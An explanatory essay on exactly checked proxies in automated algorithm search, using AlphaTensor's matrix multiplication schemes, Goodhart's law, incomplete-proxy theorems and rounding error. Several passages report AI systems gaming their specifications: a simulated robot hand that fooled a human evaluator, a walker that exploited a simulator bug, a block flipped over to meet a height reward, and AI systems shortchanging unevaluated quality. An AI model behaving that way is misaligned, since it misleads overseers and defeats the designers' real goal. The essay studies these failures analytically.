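# Exactly Verified Proxies That Miss What Designers Valued

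## What an exact check establishes and what it leaves open

An automated search is a program that produces candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the scores to look for better ones. Mathematicians and computer scientists use such searches to find faster algorithms and record-breaking constructions. In these fields, unlike in most uses of machine learning, a computer can often check a candidate without error. Even so, the score may leave out something that the people running the search wanted.

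Matrix multiplication is a simple example. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and neural networks and scientific software multiply matrices constantly. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that looks for ways to compute the product with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. Every scheme it returns is provably correct, but a scheme with fewer multiplications may be no faster on a real machine, because computers also spend time on additions and on moving data. When the team wanted speed on a particular chip, they added the measured running time to the score.

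An exact check accepts a result if and only if it has a stated property. In this case, the checker certifies that the scheme multiplies matrices. A search's objective is the quantity that designers tell it to maximize or minimize, and here the search minimizes the number of multiplications. The intended goal is what the designers wanted from the result, including whatever they did not write down. Here they wanted to multiply matrices quickly, presumably without ruining the accuracy. A proxy is a quantity that designers optimize in place of the goal because it is easier to state or measure.

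An exact check guarantees only the link between the certified property and the objective, so that a scheme with a good score does work. No checker tests whether a good score also serves the goal, which is a separate claim about machines or about what people value.

### How an exact check works

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a scheme that uses seven. It forms seven products from sums and differences of the entries, then adds and subtracts those products to get the answer. Two of the seven are

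m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂,

and the scheme gives m₃ + m₅ as the top right entry of the result. Multiplying out the brackets gives

a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂,

which is how the textbooks define that entry. The other three entries work out the same way. Since this is algebra, it covers every pair of 2×2 matrices at once, and nobody has to try the scheme on examples.

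AlphaTensor does the same bookkeeping as a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, the matrix multiplication tensor Tₙ, which records which pairs of input entries contribute to which output entry. On each move the program picks three vectors u, v and w, which together describe one multiplication, and subtracts the array u ⊗ v ⊗ w that they generate. If every entry is zero after R moves, then

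Tₙ = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ v⁽¹⁾ ⊗ w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ᴿ⁾,

and the list of moves is a correct scheme with R multiplications.

Each move subtracts one point, so the shortest list of moves gets the best score. A game that reaches the move limit with nonzero entries left in the array loses further points, equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. Fawzi and colleagues set this penalty so that a player could never gain by deliberately running out of moves. When a game clears the array, the points lost equal the number of multiplications in a working scheme.

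An exact check establishes only the statement that the computer checked. AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's scheme is applied twice. This result holds in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different schemes for 4×4 matrices, all of which use 49 multiplications.

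### A true count and a least count

An exact count of a scheme's multiplications also does not show that no other scheme could use fewer. The least possible number of multiplications is called the rank of the tensor, and a working scheme with R multiplications proves that the rank is at most R. For multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, AlphaTensor reduced the best known count from 80 to 76. Anyone can confirm that the 76-multiplication scheme works by expanding its products. Proving that 75 is impossible would require an argument that covers every possible scheme with 75 multiplications.

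A search that finds nothing is not such an argument. AlphaTensor draws its coefficients from a short list chosen in advance, such as the integers from −2 to 2, and Fawzi and colleagues concede that this could make it miss efficient schemes. The minimum number of multiplications was unknown even for 3×3 matrices when they wrote.

Sometimes the other half of the proof is possible too. The same team ran AlphaTensor on the product of a vector and a skew-symmetric matrix, whose mirror-image entries across the diagonal have opposite signs. They saw a pattern in the small solutions, extended it to every size n, and proved that the resulting algorithm works. It needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half the roughly n² that the earlier method needed. It is also asymptotically optimal, meaning that no method can improve on the leading term, n²/2, as n grows. This result is much stronger than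 a record, and it required a proof about all sizes.

### From the objective to the goal

Even if a scheme's multiplication count is correct and the lowest possible, whether the lower count saves time has to be measured, and the answer depends on the machine. The AlphaTensor team found that schemes with equal counts ran at different speeds, and that schemes tuned for one chip did less well on another.

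A user may care about rounding error or electricity as much as speed, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Fawzi and colleagues say that they did not consider numerical stability or energy use, and that a later search might optimize for them. An objective is incomplete if it leaves out something the designers value. The multiplication count is incomplete by that standard, though this alone does not make it a bad choice.

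In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. An exact check doesn't establish that a proxy meets this strict standard. It can show that the proxy improved, but the true reward may have risen or fallen.

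Designers still have good reasons to use proxies. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Barry Boehm (1983) advised project managers to replace untestable requirements with testable ones. For example, "real-time response to status queries" becomes limits of two seconds, ten seconds and two minutes for three types of query, and "adequate" memory for future growth becomes an extra 25%. He reasoned that vague requirements look definite but each party reads them differently, and the disagreement comes out much later, when it is expensive to fix.

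Each of these replacements creates a proxy. A tester can check whether a system meets the two-second limit, which the vague phrase did not allow. But the limit is only as good as the judgement behind it. If operators need an answer in half a second, a system can pass the test and still be too slow for them.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Boehm's 1984 summary of the two as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

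Boehm (1979) had made the underlying argument earlier in *Software Engineering*, which defined the field as making computers useful to people. He concluded that an engineer who turns "an arbitrary set of specifications" into a correct program has done only part of the job, because the engineer must also help work out an appropriate specification and make sure the result is useful. In one of his examples, a team did what he called a beautiful job of structured programming on an order-processing system but gave too little thought to what the system as a whole was for. The result was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure before it. Another system, equally well structured and meant to respond in real time, could not keep up with its users' actual workload. An early look at that workload would have exposed the problem.

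Not everyone uses "verification" and "validation" as Boehm did. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) gives definitions close to his, in which verification shows that software matches its specification and validation shows that the system meets its operational goals. It adds that practitioners no longer try to separate the two activities. Collofello's *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (1988) defines validation as evaluating finished software against its requirements, and verification as comparing each phase of development with the one before. He warns that the terminology is often confusing and conflicting. Boehm's definitions are more useful for thinking about automated search because they separate the written requirement from the need behind it.

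In Boehm's terms, an exact check is the strongest form of verification, but it contributes nothing to validation. Collofello reports the testing researcher William Howden's view that there is no absolute proof of correctness. A proof shows that one description of a product is equivalent to another. It does not establish that the product is correct unless somebody can also show that the formal specification reflects what the user expects.

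For matrix multiplication, an exact check compares the scheme with the textbook definition of the product, which nobody disputes. The choice to count multiplications still needs validating. In other problems the formal statement is itself open to doubt, so even a flawless proof can establish something slightly different from what people meant to prove.

Proving software correct is not always the best way to make it valuable. Some early advocates of formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying programs and proving them correct, thought that nobody should build a system that could not be proved right. Boehm, Port and Sullivan, in *Value Based Software Engineering*, call the underlying assumption, that formal methods were the best way to create value, "wildly incorrect", since people went on to create enormous value without them. They accept that proof can pay off for products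 that manufacturers make in large numbers and seldom change, such as the firmware in a car's steering gear. But they complain that engineers did not understand well enough when an investment in proof pays off. The proof cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on economics and users.

### Checks that can be fooled

Many well-known failures of optimization happened for the simpler reason that the check itself was wrong. Test suites are a common example. Collofello explains that most programs have far too many possible inputs and paths through the code to try them all. Testers therefore try only a sample, which leaves gaps. Boehm reported Howden's comparison of several methods on a set of programs containing 28 errors. The best method, path testing, detected 18, and branch testing detected 6. A search that scores programs with tests like these can give an incorrect program a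 perfect score.

Human judges can be fooled too, and so can models trained on human ratings. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. In another of its examples, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator.

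An exact check prevents a candidate from passing when it only appears correct. An incorrect multiplication scheme, for example, always fails because its expanded products do not match the definition. If a search using such a check disappoints its designers, the candidate it found still has the certified property.

Another example from Krakovna and colleagues is closer to that situation. The designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Nothing in the example suggests that the height was measured incorrectly, but the reward omitted other things the designers cared about, such as the red block being upright and aligned with the blue one.

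Noise is different from exploitability, and one search can combine an exact check with a noisy measurement. When AlphaTensor optimized for speed, an algebraic check still determined whether a scheme was correct, while a benchmark measured its running time. Fawzi and colleagues reported median speed-ups over 200 runs, with a standard deviation below 0.4 percentage points. That measurement is precise, but it lacks the algebra's generality because it applies to particular code on a particular chip.

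Proofs have had their own reliability problems. Boehm cautioned in 1979 that formal verification gave "considerably less than a full guarantee" that a program was correct, and he cited an analysis of errors in published program proofs. A modern proof checker catches slips of that sort by checking every step mechanically, but it does not resolve Howden's point, because it checks the proof against whatever statement somebody typed in.

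Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, though researchers disagree about how broadly the term applies. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

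## How optimizing an incomplete objective can help or harm

A proxy that a computer checks without error can still fail the goal in three ways. First, it may omit an attribute that the designers value, leaving that attribute to chance or to incidental details of the search program. For example, matrix multiplication schemes that use the same number of multiplications can produce different amounts of rounding error. Second, raising the score may make a valued attribute worse. Third, the proxy may track the goal only over the range of sizes, settings or machines where somebody checked the match. Designers run this risk when they use a program's length as a proxy for its running time.

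Silence may do no harm at all. A trade-off usually does harm if the search goes far enough, though it can help at first.

### A worked example

Suppose designers value two attributes, x and y, which share a budget of 10 units. Neither can be negative. The true value of a state is √x + √y, so each further unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. The designers use x alone as the proxy. A search starts at x = 4 and y = 4, with two units of the budget unspent, and raises x as far as possible.

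| State (x, y) | Proxy, x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4.00 |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 4.45 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

The move to (6, 4) uses only the slack and brings the designers very close to the best possible value, 4.47 at (5, 5). After that, x can grow only if y shrinks. By (9, 1) the designers have lost the whole gain, and at (10, 0) they are worse off than when they started. The proxy rose at every step, and every reading of it was correct.

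Whether optimizing helps also depends on the starting point. From (2, 2), where the value is 2.83, even moving all the way to (10, 0) is an improvement.

If each attribute has its own budget of 10, maximizing x brings it to 10 without requiring any change in y. If the search happens to leave y at 4, the value rises from 4.00 to 5.16. But the proxy does not measure y, so the final value can be anywhere from 3.16 to 6.32, depending on where y ends up.

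### Rewarding only what one can measure

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who finds effort burdensome and divides it among several tasks. The employer can measure only some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those measurements. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

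Call the effort on basic skills t₁ and the effort on higher-order thinking t₂, and suppose that no test measures the latter. If the test measures t₁ perfectly, and teachers put some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the rate at which the teacher's marginal cost of working on thinking skills rises with effort on basic skills, and C₂₂ is the rate at which it rises with t₂, the effort on thinking skills. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking skills.

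When neither task makes the other harder or easier, C₁₂ is zero and the school should pay the full B₁, as if thinking skills did not exist. When the tasks compete, the bonus should be smaller, and the formula even allows a negative one. When work on one task makes the other easier, the bonus should exceed B₁. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also divides by a number that grows with the error in the test and equals 1 when the test is perfect. Better measurement can therefore justify a stronger incentive, but it leaves the rest of the formula unchanged and doesn't remove the competition between tasks.

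Their most extreme example is a home-remodelling contract. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The best contract in their model pays a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because a bonus for punctuality would make the contractor focus only on punctuality. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and that, up to a point, they don't mind how they divide it between tasks.

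A search program has no such preferences and doesn't get tired, so the analogy needs adjusting. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) replace the worker's reluctance to exert effort with a fixed budget that an AI system spreads over many dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the system never puts more than the ideal amount into an uncovered dimension, and generally puts in less. This result compares the system with the ideal allocation, so the system could still do much better than doing nothing. They also acknowledge that the shortfall shrinks when work on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one.

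Wang and Huang exempt cases where the evaluation covers every dimension, which they consider technically possible in formal verification. This exemption covers fewer cases than it may seem to, since the formal statement for a multiplication scheme leaves out rounding error and electricity use.

### Why a neglected attribute falls to its minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy is certain to do damage. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and true utility U rises with every attribute. The proxy counts fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it counts. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up some of a common resource.

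They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest allowed value there. If one were higher, an optimizer could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the original state could not have been the optimum. In the budget example, the optimizer can keep trading a little y for a little x until y reaches zero.

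The argument fails when x and y have separate budgets, because cutting y frees nothing that x could use. Once x reaches its own limit, lowering y doesn't loosen the constraint, which violates the assumption that C rises strictly with every attribute. Nothing about y then follows from the theorem.

A neglected attribute can reach its floor without causing a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a theorem about the size of the loss. It requires that, for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below u. Under that condition, for any u, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes utility down to u or lower if the floor of a neglected attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. The square-root example doesn't illustrate this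 theorem because y stops at zero and value cannot become negative.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the compactness condition too weak because it does not establish that optimization does any harm with the floors as they actually are. He also finds it too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, although proxies can plainly fail with such functions too. Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some neglected attribute start above its floor and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor be worse than the start. The budget example meets the condition from (4, 4), because the best state without any y is worth only 3.16, but does not meet it from (2, 2). This test seems more useful, since designers can ask directly whether they would accept the best outcome that contains no y. However, it concerns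 only where the optimization ends and does not show how soon the harm arrives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when an incomplete proxy helps. If the neglected attributes stay fixed and the proxy weighs the others as true utility does, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility, as in the move from (4, 4) to (6, 4). Trading away neglected attributes can also help, as long as a unit of the resource adds more utility when used for the proxy's attributes than for the neglected ones. Starting from (2, 8), swapping y for x raises the value from 4.24 to 4.47 at (5, 5), and further swaps lower it. Designers could in principle change the proxy at that point. Neth replies that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. This objection is weaker in algorithm search, where designers can often measure the neglected attribute and leave it out only because measuring it for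 every candidate would be slow.

### Proxies that count everything, and proxies that match almost everywhere

Adding y to the score may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every valued attribute but weight the attributes incorrectly against each other. For example, the proxy 2x + y equals 10 + x when the whole budget is used, so the search ends at (10, 0) again and the designers get 3.16.

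Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this type drives true value to or below a given level if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value that low. In their example, a restaurant system trained to increase both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction entirely. The theorem shows that such a proxy exists but, as Cross and colleagues state, not how likely one is. The shape of the score also matters a good deal. Maximizing 2√x + √y, which also overweights x by a factor of two, leads to (8, 2) and a true value of 4.24, because it keeps the diminishing returns that the linear score leaves out.

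Another result from Cross and colleagues bears on limited range. There is always a proxy that matches true value to within a small tolerance on all but a tiny fraction of the states that designers sample, yet has its maximum at the worst state of all. To build one, they in essence copy the true value function and add a spike at its lowest point, thin enough for the sampling to miss. They admit that such a function isn't very natural, but its existence means that agreement on checked states cannot by itself guarantee anything about the one state that a strong optimizer will pick.

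Designers therefore have to choose how far to optimize as well as what to optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers AI systems that act in complex environments. It gives conditions under which pursuing virtually any fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe if the system is capable enough. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. A search that outputs only a multiplication scheme can do far less damage, but the same reasoning supports stopping at (6, 4) instead of (10, 0).

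### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. An exact check removes the part of each problem that comes from misreading or falsifying the measure, but the rest can be large.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest measure also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a candidate that measures 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. The result can be worse when extreme noise is more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the noise has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become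 negatively correlated among the top scores. An exact count has no such noise, but it can still omit things that matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, where even perfect measurements of height would not help. If shooting skill varied independently of height, the tallest players would on average shoot as well as anyone else, and omitting skill from the measure would only deprive the selectors of the chance to choose for it.

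The extremal form occurs when optimization pushes the measure into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design tolerance. They also mention that wind speed depends on height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer. An exact instrument would fix only the first problem. This is the failure of limited range, which exact checks mostly don't prevent. Trade-offs can cause it too. Neth points out that once optimization drives neglected attributes to their minimum, earlier correlations with those attributes disappear.

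The causal form arises because acting on a system changes it. For example, if a builder picks a site for its wind speed and then fills it with windmills, the windmills slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen without uncertainty or misunderstanding. They also count a teacher who alters grades as an example of this form. An exact check prevents the equivalent of altering grades, because a scheme with 49 multiplications would fail a check for 47. But a search can still find a scheme that really lowers the count in a way that adds work elsewhere.

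In the adversarial form, someone with different aims exploits the measure. According to a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Flawless inspection would have caught fake cobras but not the breeders, because their cobras were real.

### Choosing among equal scores

When several candidates share the best score, designers can use a second criterion to choose among them without lowering that score. With separate budgets, every state with x = 10 has the same proxy score. Choosing the one with the most y gives (10, 10), which has the highest value of any state, 6.32. With the shared budget, only (10, 0) reaches x = 10, so there is no tie to break. A tie-break recovers all of the lost value only if one of the tied candidates is also the best overall.

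Cases in between are common. Suppose the budget is shared but something else caps x at 6. The tied states then range from (6, 0), worth 2.45, to (6, 4), worth 4.45. With the tie-break, the designers get nearly all the value they could have had.

Ties are common when the score is a whole number, such as a count of multiplications, and rare when it is a finely measured time. Without ties, designers can accept any score within some margin of the best, but they then give up some of the score to recover what it leaves out. For example, accepting x ≥ 9 under the shared budget allows (9, 1), which lowers x by one unit and raises the true value from 3.16 to 4.00.

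If designers choose no second criterion, something else still breaks the tie. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, ties are broken by a candidate's place in a fixed list unrelated to anyone's preferences. The result can be better with Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed-price contractor, who is indifferent between ways of dividing the work and so can follow the owner's wishes. A search needs an explicit rule for breaking ties, and it must continue after finding the first candidate with the best score.

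The rule also requires designers to know what they left out and to measure it under the right conditions. If two programs tie on small inputs, a second measurement on small inputs may separate them, but it could easily favour the one that is slower on large inputs.

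## Matrix multiplication: equal multiplication counts, unequal numerical error

Two matrix multiplication schemes can use the same number of multiplications and both pass the algebraic check, yet one can give much less accurate answers. The check assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The effect of rounding depends on a scheme's coefficients, which are the numbers it multiplies matrix entries by before adding them together. The multiplication count doesn't include any information about these coefficients.

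### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's scheme for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B fits in a small table with one product per row. For each row, the program combines the listed entries of A, combines the listed entries of B, multiplies the two results, and adds the product to the listed entries of the answer C with the sign shown.

| Product | Entries of A | Entries of B | Goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
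| m₁ | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ + c₂₂ |
| m₂ | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | c₂₁ − c₂₂ |
| m₃ | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | c₁₂ + c₂₂ |
| m₄ | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | c₁₁ + c₂₁ |
| m₅ | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | −c₁₁ + c₁₂ |
| m₆ | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | c₂₂ |
| m₇ | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ |

Reading down the last column gives c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, and the other entries follow in the same way.

Each row is also one term u ⊗ v ⊗ w of a tensor decomposition. The three vectors hold the coefficients from the three columns, so m₅ corresponds to (a₁₁ + a₁₂) ⊗ b₂₂ ⊗ (−c₁₁ + c₁₂). The seven terms add up to the tensor T₂. The school method is a table with eight simpler rows, such as the row with entries a₁₁, b₁₁ and c₁₁.

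AlphaTensor's game amounts to writing such a table one row at a time and losing one point per row. Fawzi and colleagues report that, in most of the interesting cases, the program chooses from more than 10¹² possible rows at each move. A correct table's score depends only on the number of rows, not on what the rows contain.

Strassen's scheme saves a multiplication but needs more additions. For 2×2 matrices, the school method needs 4 additions and Strassen's scheme needs 18, according to *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025). A later variant by Shmuel Winograd needs 15 additions and the same number of multiplications as Strassen's.

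### Why one multiplication fewer matters

The scheme saves one multiplication in eight but needs 14 extra additions. This tradeoff is worthwhile because the scheme also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Every product in the table has its A factor on the left and its B factor on the right, and the algebra doesn't require swapping them, so each aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ can stand for a block of a larger matrix.

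Suppose a scheme multiplies n×n grids with R products, and the matrices have size N = nᵏ. Cutting each matrix into an n×n grid of blocks turns one problem of size N into R problems of size N/n. Doing the same to each of those gives R² problems of size N/n². After k levels the blocks are single numbers, and Rᵏ multiplications remain. Since k = log_n N,

Rᵏ = R^(log_n N) = N^(log_n R).

The additions don't spoil this. Each level has R times as many problems as the one above it, and each problem has blocks with n² times fewer entries, so the work on additions grows by a factor of R/n² from level to level. In all the schemes here R is larger than n², so the lowest level dominates and the additions also grow like N^(log_n R). If one level uses q additions and scalings of blocks, the total is

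(1 + q/(R − n²)) × N^(log_n R) − (q/(R − n²)) × N².

For Strassen's scheme, with q = 18 and R − n² = 3, this comes to about 7N^2.807 − 6N² operations, compared with 2N³ − N² for the school method. The product count R sets the exponent, while the additions affect only the constant in front, so people searching for fast schemes minimize R.

For N = 1024, which is 4⁵, the school method takes about 1,074 million multiplications. Schemes that multiply 4×4 grids using 49, 48 and 47 products, applied recursively, take about 282, 255 and 229 million. These counts don't determine whether a real machine finishes sooner or how low the exponent can go.

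### From 49 products to 48

In 2022, AlphaTensor found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 products. The scheme brings the exponent below 2.778, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where there is no rounding error. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did no better than the 49 products of two-level Strassen.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses evolutionary search to direct code-writing language models, found a correct scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 products of complex numbers. These are numbers of the form x + yi, where i² = −1. Multiplying two of them takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so for real matrices 48 complex products can easily be more work than 49 real ones.

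In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) present a scheme without complex numbers, which they first posted in June 2025. They obtained it by finding a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's coefficients into fractions. The scheme still uses 48 products and works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-product scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix.

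This repair made the scheme much more useful without changing its score.

### Where the rounding error comes from

Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits and double-precision numbers about sixteen, so almost every operation rounds its result. The larger the number, the larger the possible rounding error. The school method computes c₁₁ from only a₁₁b₁₁ and a₁₂b₂₁. Strassen's m₁ also contains a₁₁b₂₂, which is not part of c₁₁ and is removed by subtracting m₅. Such unwanted terms cancel completely in algebra, but on a computer the rounding errors they introduce remain in the result.

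*Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (Ballard, Benson and colleagues, 2016) measures this effect with a stability factor, E. It is one version of the growth factor, a number computed from the coefficients that bounds how much each level of recursion amplifies rounding error. For each product that goes into an output entry, the calculation multiplies three numbers: the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in the product's A factor, the same sum for its B factor, and the absolute value of the coefficient with which the product enters the output. It then adds the results for that entry. The growth factor is the largest such total over all output entries.

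For Strassen's first entry, c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, the four products contribute

2 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12.

The entry c₂₂ also gives 12, and the other two give 4, so Strassen's growth factor is 12. The school method's c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ gives 1 + 1 = 2. If no matrix entry is larger than 1, each entry of the true product is at most 2, but the products that Strassen's scheme adds up can have a total size of 12.

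Ballard and colleagues prove that after L levels of recursion, with the school method used for the remaining blocks, no entry of the answer is off by more than

(K/nᴸ + QL) × (K/nᴸ) × Eᴸ × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖ × ε,

apart from much smaller terms. Here K is the number of columns of A, ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the sizes of the largest entries, ε is the relative error of one rounding, and Q is a smaller number that depends on how many terms the scheme adds together. With Strassen's scheme and a large K, each level shrinks the first two factors by 2 × 2 and multiplies the bound by 12, so the bound roughly triples. Three levels cost a factor of about 27.

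That is a worst case. Programs rarely use more than a few levels, and Ballard and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy in typical use is "not prohibitive".

### One scheme, many sets of coefficients

The growth factor can change while the number of products stays the same. For any invertible matrices U, V and W of the right sizes,

(UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹,

because V⁻¹V cancels in the middle. One can therefore transform A and B, run a scheme on the transformed matrices, and undo U and W at the end. If one works the transformations into the scheme's coefficients, the result is a new scheme with exactly as many products. Sidebottom (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, describes every scheme as one member of such a family. All members multiply matrices exactly and cost the same number of products, but they amplify rounding errors by different amounts. For 2×2 matrices there is only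 one family, so every scheme with seven products is Strassen's in other coordinates.

A simple change of coordinates shows how far this can go. Let U and W do nothing, and let V multiply the second coordinate by s. In the table, every entry from the second column of A is now divided by s and every entry from the second row of B is multiplied by s. For example, m₅ becomes (a₁₁ + a₁₂/s) × (s × b₂₂). The four products in c₁₁ now contribute

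(1 + 1/s)(1 + s) + (1/s)(s + 1) + (1 + 1/s)s + (2/s)(2s) = 8 + 2s + 2/s.

This is also the largest total among the four entries, so it is the growth factor.

| s | Products | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 7 | 28.2 |
| 100 | 7 | 208.02 |

An exact check correctly accepts every row of this table, and a search that minimizes the number of products scores all the rows equally. But at s = 100 each level multiplies the error bound by about 52 instead of 3, and this factor grows without limit as s increases.

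AlphaTensor's designers, Fawzi and colleagues, used changes of coordinates to help the search. The program searched in about 100,000 randomly chosen coordinate systems, because a solution in any of them converts into a scheme with the same number of multiplications in the usual one. They allowed only transformations that keep whole-number coefficients whole, partly for numerical stability. But when they searched for low multiplication counts, the reward did not include accuracy.

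On the mailing list of BLIS, a library of matrix routines, Brown (2022) quoted the E values from the paper's supplement. Two levels of Strassen have E = 12² = 144, and the schemes AlphaTensor discovered range from 136 to 1046. The best is slightly more accurate than Strassen's by this measure, although the team didn't reward stability. The worst has an error bound about seven times as large as Strassen's after one level of 4×4 recursion, and about fifty times as large after two.

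This looks like an omission rather than a trade-off, because choosing inaccurate schemes did not improve the search's score. Earlier evidence from Ballard and colleagues fits that reading. They collected 479 schemes that multiply a 4×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix with 20 products, and recorded each scheme's Q, E and number of nonzero coefficients, which affects speed. The schemes had 208 different combinations of these three numbers. The lowest values were 130 nonzero coefficients, Q = 12 and E = 32, and no scheme reached more than one of these minima. The trade-off was mild, though, since the scheme with the fewest nonzero coefficients had E = 34. Another scheme, also with 20 products, was worse on all three measures, with 156 nonzero coefficients, Q = 26 and E = 132.

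Six years before AlphaTensor, Ballard and colleagues wrote that people searching for fast schemes typically look only at the number of products.

### Choosing a more accurate member

All members of a family use the same number of multiplications, so designers can choose among them by accuracy. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) turned this into a general procedure in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*. The procedure begins by searching a scheme's family for members with a smaller growth factor.

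In July 2026 the same team applied it to the scheme with 48 products, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026). They first found the member of the family that minimizes a smooth quantity closely related to the growth factor. Then they tried random reflections, which do not change that quantity but do change how many coefficients are zero, and kept a version that needs relatively few additions. The growth factor fell from 38.2 to 25.5, a third less at every level of recursion. These figures use a different norm from the one that gives 12 for Strassen's algorithm, so they are not comparable with that number or with AlphaTensor's 136 to 1046.

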